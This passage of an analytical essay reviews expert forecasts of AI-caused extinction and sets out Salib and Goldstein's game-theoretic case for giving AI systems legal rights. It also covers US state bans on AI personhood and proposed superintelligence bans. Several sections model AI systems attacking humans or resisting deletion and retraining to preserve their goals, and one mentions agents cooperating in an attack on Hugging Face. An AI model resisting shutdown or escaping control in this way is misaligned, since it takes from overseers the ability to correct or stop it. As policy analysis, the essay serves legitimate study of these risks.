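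The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, yet the researchers it surveyed gave even odds by 2042. This difference may be due more to who answered than to the definitions.

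In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about AI killing at least 10 per cent of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek report of a *Bloomberg* article that relied on the institute's surveys concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high. A disaster that killed 10 per cent of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, which is very far from a robots-alone future.

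The institute reported the panel's forecast as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panellists would later say that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that this share would be 23 per cent could give that answer while seeing no chance that a majority would agree. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error.

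### Wording and selection

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation will become fully automatable. In the latest survey, the first group gave even odds of this happening by 2042, and the second by 2098. Those dates are 56 years apart, down from 69 in 2023, though they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to how the questions are framed.

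The 2023 survey's results on extinction were similarly puzzling. The median estimate was 5 per cent for a disaster from any AI cause, but 10 per cent when some researchers were asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Perhaps mentioning loss of control made the disaster easier to imagine.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the answer format. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when answering in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when answering in odds. Neither figure can safely be quoted as what the public believes.

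Low response rates are another weakness. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that only 15 per cent of those invited had answered and that unworried researchers might not have opened the survey. If the nine in ten who ignored the latest survey would have given an average of 5 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but this does not show whether the unworried members of each group stayed away. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

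Selection might also have lowered the figures. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew from. Some people who have worked at such companies give high estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in interviews by the campaign group Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

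Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University that used nearly the same question as AI Impacts'. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference in results, but people who attend an event about extinction from AI are also probably more worried about it than most.

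Language models cannot provide a better sample. Kauk asked 241 of them AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers fell between only 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written. Treating the models as 241 further opinions would therefore count the same people again.

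### The record on AI progress

AI researchers have repeatedly brought their forecasts forward. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected to wait 45 years for even odds of machines doing every task. By the end of 2024, respondents expected to wait 18 years, which moved the date from about 2061 to about 2042. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Researchers may have been correcting a mistake or overreacting to one product.

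Short-term forecasts are easier to check because the outcomes are now known. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than the experts on at least one measure. In spring 2026, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

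This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that put AGI far in the future. It is a much weaker reason to raise every estimate of extinction, since people who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics may also have underestimated how quickly engineers would learn to control it. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, because no one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast.

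### Other disasters, machine experience and the public

Some alarming figures concern much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continued. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused losses of that size.

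The risk categories overlap, so these figures can't be combined as if they were independent. Doing so with eighteen risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against adding the risks up in this way.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collected expert forecasts about machine experience. These are relevant to whether the robots in a robots-alone future would have experiences, but not to whether people would survive. The participants who agreed to be named include Tarsney, Dung, Salib and Goldstein, who have all published arguments about AI takeover or AI rights. Asking people who have studied the subject is sensible, but those who thought digital minds impossible would have had less reason to study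 them, so they may be underrepresented.

Polls of the public mostly measure fear. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63 per cent thought people were at least somewhat likely to lose control of AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans in a later poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. These results cannot be compared with the researchers' estimates, because "somewhat likely" may mean 10 per cent to one person and 60 per cent to another.

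A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio also cites, is slightly more relevant to coexistence. Only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts. But someone could expect a bad effect because of lost jobs and still be sure that people and machines will go on living together. To measure views on coexistence, pollsters would have to describe both futures and ask about each.

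### Building an estimate from its parts

Without a direct survey, an estimate can be built as a chain. Let s be the chance that machines become self-sufficient. Let l be the chance that people lose control, given that machines are self-sufficient, and let n be the chance that no people survive, given both. The chance of a robots-alone future by this route is

P = s × l × n.

The inputs in this table are illustrations, not anyone's forecast.

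| | s | l | n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25% |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% |

The high result is about 200 times the low one, mostly because of l and n. Self-sufficiency matters less in the long run, because even Lee thinks it will probably come eventually, but it matters much more if the forecast has a deadline. Using Lee's figure of under 10 per cent for the next 20 years and the middle values for the other links, the result for that period is less than 1 per cent.

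The survey figures can give a rough value for part of the chain. If we use the researchers' mean of 18.3 per cent for s × l, and Greenblatt's guess of a one in four chance that everyone dies after a takeover for n, their product is about 4.6 per cent. Using the researchers' median instead gives 2.5 per cent. Both results are crude, partly because the survey question also covers disasters that would leave no working machines behind.

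Averaging uncertain inputs before multiplying them can give too low a result. Suppose someone thinks the low and high rows are equally likely to be right. The average of the two results is 25 per cent, but averaging each column first and then multiplying gives only 12 per cent, because that method ignores that the pessimistic values go together. For example, if alignment turns out to be very hard, people are more likely to lose control and also less likely to survive afterwards.

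The chain leaves out several routes to a future of robots alone. People could choose machine successors or turn themselves into uploads without losing control. They could also dwindle through low birth rates, or kill one another with engineered diseases while self-sufficient machines carried on. Including these routes would raise the total, but a full estimate would also have to subtract the cases in which the machine civilisation later collapsed.

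The probability left after subtracting the result from 100 per cent covers several outcomes, not only a shared society. With the middle values, machines never become self-sufficient in 20 per cent of cases, people survive without control in about 17 per cent, and people stay in control of machines that could manage without them in another 56 per cent. Some cases in this last group would be shared societies, but in others people might keep highly capable machines out of ordinary life altogether.

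## Giving machines legal rights, or refusing them

How the law treats machines that could manage without people may affect whether people keep control of them. At present, an AI system is property. Its owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and courts and police will support the owner against anyone who interferes. Salib and Goldstein think this will push people and machines into conflict. In 2026 they proposed in the *Virginia Law Review* giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Several American states have meanwhile passed laws to stop machines from getting any such rights.

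### Attack or ignore

The proposal covers AI systems that have somewhat different goals from people and can predict how others will act. They must also have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning that people cannot reliably control them but could still win a fight against them.

A company has good reason to replace such a system. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, a successor with an overlap of 80 per cent is worth much more to the company. The old system has a reason to fight back, because it cannot achieve its goals once it has been deleted. The company gets all the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the old system will fight.

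Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Each side can attack (try to disable the other permanently) or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

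Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. That order rests on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains a great deal and that it is better to strike than to be struck. If a lone attacker got only 2,500, perhaps because the fighting would destroy most of what it hoped to seize, neither side would attack a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game is therefore a good test of a remedy, but it is not evidence that people and machines will face these payoffs.

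Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them and have nothing more to lose.

### A right not to be shut down

An obvious remedy is to forbid owners to delete or reprogram their AI systems. Owners could still make the systems work for them almost all the time, so in this version of the game humans choose between exploiting the AIs and ignoring them, and the AIs choose between attacking and obeying. If humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey, the humans get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500. Neither side would gain by switching, since the humans would get 3,000 by ignoring the AIs and the AIs would get 1,000 by attacking.

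This peace lasts only while humans exploit the AIs. If people became kinder and left them alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

It is also fragile. Let T be the total that the two sides share when humans exploit and AIs obey. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so peace requires

T > 1,000 + 3,000.

In the example, a lone attacker's payoff, T, is 5,000, which makes a deal possible. Salib and Goldstein show that if T were 3,999, no such right could keep the peace, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

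The AIs would also have little reason to trust the promise. Humans lose whatever the AIs gain from the right, so humans will always be tempted to take it back. The temptation is greater if AIs are becoming stronger, because a side that expects to be weaker later has a reason to strike now.

### Trading instead of fighting

A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, since the victim of a successful attack would have no court left to sue in. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

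Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If they trade at a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without a court, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, so the seller would not risk the deal. If a court makes cheats pay damages, a cheat ends up with only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends all trade between them. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then do better by trading than by attacking. Mutual attack is still possible, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 if it also attacks and nothing if it doesn't. But each side now prefers peace if it trusts the other to prefer it too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag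 only if they all stay at their posts.

The figure of 1,667 depends on two generous assumptions. One is that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter how long it has been trading, as if it had to give back its earlier profits. In a smaller version of the game in the article's appendix, three trades worth 4 each, or 12 in total, beat an attack worth 10. But a player that traded twice, kept its earnings and then attacked would have 18. A player should compare the gain from attacking with the gain from future trade only, so a long record of peaceful trade doesn't prevent an attack by itself, and trade remains the better choice only while at least 1,667 more trades are still to come.

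The other assumption is that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each trade is worth β times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth

3 ÷ (1 − β),

which exceeds 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, peace would survive if the AIs discounted the future by up to about 20 per cent a year. With one trade a week, the limit would be about 3 per cent. A constant risk that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as impatience. Larger trades would relax these limits, so the argument works best when the yearly gains from trade are large compared with what a winner could seize.

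Evidence from human conflicts lends the argument some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But all these people were trading with other people of roughly equal ability, and neither side could expect to do without the other's labour soon.

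### Machines too strong to need people

An AI might become so strong that it has no reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and gives each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent.

If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, they would expect to get 72 per cent of the world from war, and humans would expect 8 per cent. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but the AIs could insist on at least 72 per cent. If the war destroyed nothing, they could insist on 90 per cent, and peace would save nothing for the two sides to share. A peaceful deal can therefore remain possible after a large shift in power, but humans' share of the world may shrink a great deal.

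Salib and Goldstein reply that only an extraordinarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. It would have to be able to win a war with almost no losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted, and have no use for human work. They suggest that people could keep war very damaging for machines by setting up a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Losing these chips would hurt the machines more than it hurt people. But machines might disable the system first or build their own chip plants, and a false alarm would be expensive.

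Contrary to the reply, an AI could prefer war without being invulnerable, as long as it expected to gain more from war than from future trade. Trade with people becomes less valuable as machines take over their work. Comparative advantage keeps that trade valuable only while machines are short of something that people don't need. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had only resources to trade, trade would end once machines had bought what they wanted, and giving machines rights would then no longer protect people.

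### Machines that buy instead of fight

An AI that can own property can also save up for weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make little difference for weak systems, which people can control anyway, or for very strong ones, which could win a war regardless of the law. They argue that systems in between would attack soon if they had no rights, so at worst rights would delay the war. Salib and Goldstein admit that the delay could make the war deadlier if the AI used its wealth to become unbeatable.

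Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. They would have no right to copy themselves freely, and no general right to privacy, because secrecy would make it harder for people to judge the AIs' strength. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had helped an AI to escape control, even if the breach had not yet hurt anyone. Fines could deter an AI with property because it has something to lose, unlike an AI that expects deletion. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have the vote.

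The claim that rights would at worst delay a war holds only if AIs without rights would soon attack. They might not attack if training had given most of them scruples, or if they thought they would lose. In that case, giving them rights could create a danger by making them richer.

A more serious difficulty is that people can lose their influence without a war. Machines that kept every contract could still eventually outbid people for land, because they would reinvest income that households would spend. The law could cap machines' landholdings or tax their capital, but either measure would reduce what machines gained from peace and so weaken their reason to keep it.

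### More than two players

Treating all AIs as one player makes sense if they are copies with the same goals. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since hundreds of agents cooperated, although others did not join in. If AIs have different goals, people need to keep the peace with each of them. If 100 independent AIs each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 63 per cent. But AIs with property to protect might help to stop the attacker, which is a reason to give them rights.

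Humans also act separately. A company that cheats an AI keeps the profit, while other people share the risk of retaliation. Courts can punish a company in their own country, but they have little power over a foreign government that treats AIs as property. If an AI facing deletion abroad decided to attack, it might attack other countries as well as the one that had threatened it.

### Whether people would keep their word

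Even if an AI won its case in court, a legislature could tax away what it had won. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments rarely do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who cannot vote, because they would lose the benefits of trade. But governments don't always act so sensibly. The Portuguese Inquisition, as Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote, confiscated the property of merchants it suspected of being secretly Jewish, and foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones.

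Even if trade with AIs is very profitable, it may not happen without a change in the law. Neighbours can often settle disputes through reputation alone, but an economy of strangers needs courts. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that companies would give an outdated system its own bank account unless the law required it. In a stag hunt, passing the law would also help by showing AIs that people intended to cooperate.

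For this reason they would grant the rights before any AI became dangerous. People would then be giving up work they could have taken for nothing, so AIs would have more reason to believe them. But the systems must first be able to use the rights sensibly. Children can make foolish deals, so most American states let them cancel their contracts. Some of today's AI systems make foolish deals too. One customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

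Granting rights early is risky because people might be unable to reverse the decision. Salib and Goldstein expect that if AIs did something terrible, people would unite to withdraw their rights. But an AI that had kept all its promises could foresee this and fear losing its rights because another AI had frightened the public. It would then have less reason to trust the law. A rule that only the guilty AI lost its rights would be more credible, though politicians might not keep to it in an emergency. Politicians might also be unable to withdraw the rights if AIs already ran the power grid and the banks.

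Because of these difficulties, the proposal is useful mainly while AIs are strong enough to fight but still have much to gain from people. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

### Law before shared values

Robin Hanson had argued for something similar in his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living with robots to moving to another country. Someone choosing where to live, he argued, would care less about how the inhabitants answered a values survey than about whether they traded on good terms and obeyed laws against theft and violence. He concluded that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about keeping a law that both sides can accept.

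This helps because nobody has to settle which human values a machine should have. Machines might also want courts to protect them from one another, which would give them a reason to preserve the legal system. But a legal system can work well for its members while excluding others. Roman courts enforced contracts between citizens while Roman law treated slaves as property. Machines could likewise keep reliable courts for themselves and stop recognising human property. For people to stay inside the system, machines would still need to have some concern for them or some continuing need for them.

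### The European proposal for "electronic persons"

European politicians considered legal personhood for a more modest purpose, to give victims someone to sue when a machine's behaviour could not easily be traced to a human mistake. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. In the long run, the most advanced ones might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

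More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018. The Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it said in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems had no legal personality. The Commission never proposed the new status.

The main weakness of making machines legal persons is that a manufacturer could say its self-driving car should pay for an accident, when the car might own nothing (Chesterman, 2026, *From Slaves to Synths*). Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each a legal person with £10,000 in the bank, and one causes an injury that costs £2 million. The victim could collect only 0.5% of the damages, even though the company's robots had £10 million between them.

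The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the best-known critic of machine personhood, argued in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people design and own robots, and so should remain responsible for them. She thought it would be a mistake to build robots to which people owed moral duties. In 2017 she and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that the law should not recognise purely synthetic persons, partly because people could use such entities to avoid liability and victims would find it hard to hold the entities themselves to account.

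A similar case involved the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments with its own legal personality. It ran out of money in 1985 while trying to support the price of tin, and English courts later ruled that its creditors could not recover the debts from its member states.

Bryson's objection is strong against a machine without money, but weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would let AIs own property and so give them something to pay with. A legislature could also require every machine person to carry insurance. But a company could assign its riskiest work to the machines with the fewest assets, so the law would have to keep the company liable for anything the insurance did not cover.

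Chesterman gives two reasons for recognising a legal person: convenience and moral worth. Convenience explains why companies can own property and appear in court, while moral worth explains why the law should protect people even when this is inconvenient. He thinks neither reason yet justifies personhood for AI. Existing law already allows software to conclude contracts for its users, and a company, unlike an AI system, is a group of people. In his view, no current system has shown that it is conscious. He concludes that most countries could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so now.

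American courts gave a different reason for refusing personhood to two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. They held that rights go with duties, which a chimpanzee cannot bear. Chesterman reports the objection that babies have no such duties either. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, it would oddly give a machine that could keep contracts and pay fines a better claim to personhood than an animal that can suffer.

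Chesterman does not want to rule out recognition forever, but one of his options for now is to let AI systems act for people and never in their own name. A human or a company would then remain responsible for every contract. However, an AI's owner could still take everything it earned, so the AI would not have the independent stake in peace that Salib and Goldstein want. Chesterman's option protects people who are injured while the law still controls machines and their owners, whereas Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for machines that might soon be strong enough to challenge that control.

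### American laws against machine personhood

Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also rules out personhood for animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota put a similar exclusion into its legal definition of a person. Utah forbids courts and other government bodies from recognising a list of non-human things as persons, including AI, land, plants and the weather.

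As these lists suggest, AI was often not the main concern. A Washington legislator introduced a similar bill after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an opinion article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 categories.

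The three older statutes deal only with legal personhood, though Rost also describes these laws as closing the question of AI consciousness. A state can bar AI from suing and still leave scientists to decide whether it feels anything. Missouri's bill goes further and declares AI systems "non-sentient", as does Ohio's House Bill 469, which would have the law treat no AI system as conscious or self-aware. The Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or managing companies.

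Tennessee has since joined the states with such a law. Senate Bill 837, which Rost's article lists as pending, became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The Senate passed it 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2. The original version also defined "life" and "natural person". According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate replaced all of its definitions with one sentence that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code.

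The sponsors' reasons included companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who had tried to run an AI system for public office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported on 20 April that the bill had cleared a Senate committee but was not yet law. Ohio's bill was pending in June, when The Regulatory Review published Rost's article.

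### Who pays when a machine causes harm

The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wants to prevent companies from blaming their AI for accidents. He told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, also worries that the people who build a machine might deny responsibility if the law made it a person.

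Refusing personhood removes that excuse but does not decide who should pay. If a household robot injures a guest in Tennessee, the guest cannot sue the robot, and may still have to prove that its owner or maker was at fault. Froomkin thinks it would be more useful to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because different liability rules apply to each. A law could also require whoever puts a machine into use to pay for the harm it causes and to carry insurance. That would help victims whether or not the machine was a legal person.

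The statutes could matter more in the future. Contracts, property and compensation for harm are mostly matters of state law in the United States, so a state with such a ban would have to repeal or amend it before trying Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

### Sunset clauses and the challenge to Utah's law

None of the state laws and bills that Rost discusses has an expiry date. He proposes a sunset clause, under which a ban would lapse after ten years unless the legislature renewed it. Failing that, the law could require a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. He offers as a model the British standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops.

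He argues that experts are too uncertain for permanent answers. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He also warns that a law can discourage research it doesn't forbid. In 1996 the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using federal money to promote gun control, and funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 per cent. But unlike the AI laws, that measure threatened researchers' own funding.

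Rost exaggerates when he calls the bans permanent, since a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote. With a sunset clause, a ban would lapse unless a majority voted to keep it. If companies or their machines had gained political influence by then, they would only need to prevent that vote to end the ban. A compulsory review after ten years would bring new evidence before the legislature without this risk, because the ban would stay in force unless a majority voted to repeal it.

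The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the chimpanzee cases, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers because legislators have taken over a decision that belongs to judges. The Regulatory Review described the case as pending. If the challenge succeeded, Utah's courts would be free to consider machine personhood again, but no machine would become a person as a result. Judging by the Tommy and Kiko cases, the courts would probably be cautious.

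### A company with nobody in it

A machine might get most of the benefits of personhood without being a legal person. Since 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that company law may already allow this. A founder sets up a limited liability company, transfers software to it, and writes an agreement that binds the company to follow the software's decisions. The founder, who is the company's only member, then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the software decides when the company does these things.

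Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks the founder's agreement could override this rule in some states, but critics doubt that courts would accept it. Alternatively, two companies could own each other. As the lawyer Katherine Forrest told SAN, "You can have legal persons who are owned by other legal persons."

Tennessee's new sentence would not obviously prevent such an arrangement, because the company would be the legal person and the machine would only control it. The company would have all three rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but none of the special duties they would impose on machines, such as limits on buying weapons or improving their own abilities. A state could therefore refuse machines legal personhood and still leave them a way to accumulate property with less supervision than if it had openly granted them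 rights.

Legislatures could make this harder by requiring every company to have human members and dissolving any that lost them. British law already requires at least one human director. But a machine could pay someone to hold the post and sign whatever it produced. The law would also have to make that person answer for the company's actions, and ban the arrangement if nobody with enough money or insurance was willing to take on that responsibility.

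For now, control of the hardware is a stronger safeguard than company law. The most capable models run on computers owned by their developers or cloud companies. A memberless company would have to rent access to such a model, and the supplier could cut off that access. This safeguard would weaken if the company could run an equally capable model on its own computers, and anyone can already download capable models.

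## Bans, licences and treaties on the most capable systems

Governments that control the hardware could go further than company law and stop anyone from building the most capable machines. A permanent ban on superintelligence aims at neither future. If it worked, it would prevent the takeovers that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, but a shared society also needs highly capable machines. A ban that began just above human ability would still allow a society shared with AGI. It would also allow gradual disempowerment, because a machine can undercut a worker or replace a soldier without being cleverer than either.

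A delay is meant to give researchers time to work on alignment, and governments time to build up public funds, reserve offices for humans and train inspectors. If they did none of this, people would face much the same danger a few years later.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the act would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It defines this as a system that either outperforms people in most areas of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

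Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" people, which would have included AGI. Within three weeks, the definition had changed to allow machines that only equal people. The ban's scope still depends heavily on which people are the benchmark. Today's best models probably beat an average adult at most written exams, so the ban might already apply if that is the standard. It might not apply for years if the benchmark is a panel of specialists.

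The second definition is hard to test, since a direct test would mean letting a system try to overthrow humanity. The bill therefore also bans "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Evaluators can test for these traits more easily, but a literal ban on the capacity to deceive would cover models already on sale, so regulators would have to decide how much of that capacity to allow.

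Work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations, would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, even without evidence that the systems had become safer. A president who disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who liked AI could shorten it by quickly appointing officials who wrote weak rules.

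After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A system that can escape is dangerous even while its developers are testing it, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test. Requiring plans early and letting the department monitor systems at every stage would therefore protect people more than the final approval, which comes late.

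Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that company decision-makers who acted recklessly could be imprisoned and that the state could seize assets connected with a breach. The department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

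The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a rival Senate bill from September 2025, sets fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year could pay the minimum fine every day for less than 1 per cent of that revenue, so the minimum would deter it less than prison or dissolution would.

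The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, work with allies and export controls. It remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill with a similar aim, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

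### Open letters and voluntary pauses

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, the text of an earlier bill from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes the statement among its findings. The statement's conditions fit the purpose of a delay better than the new bill's do, because they concern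 what people know about the machines. But they are vague enough that scientists could argue for years about whether they had reached a consensus, and a company's own experts would have a financial interest in the answer.

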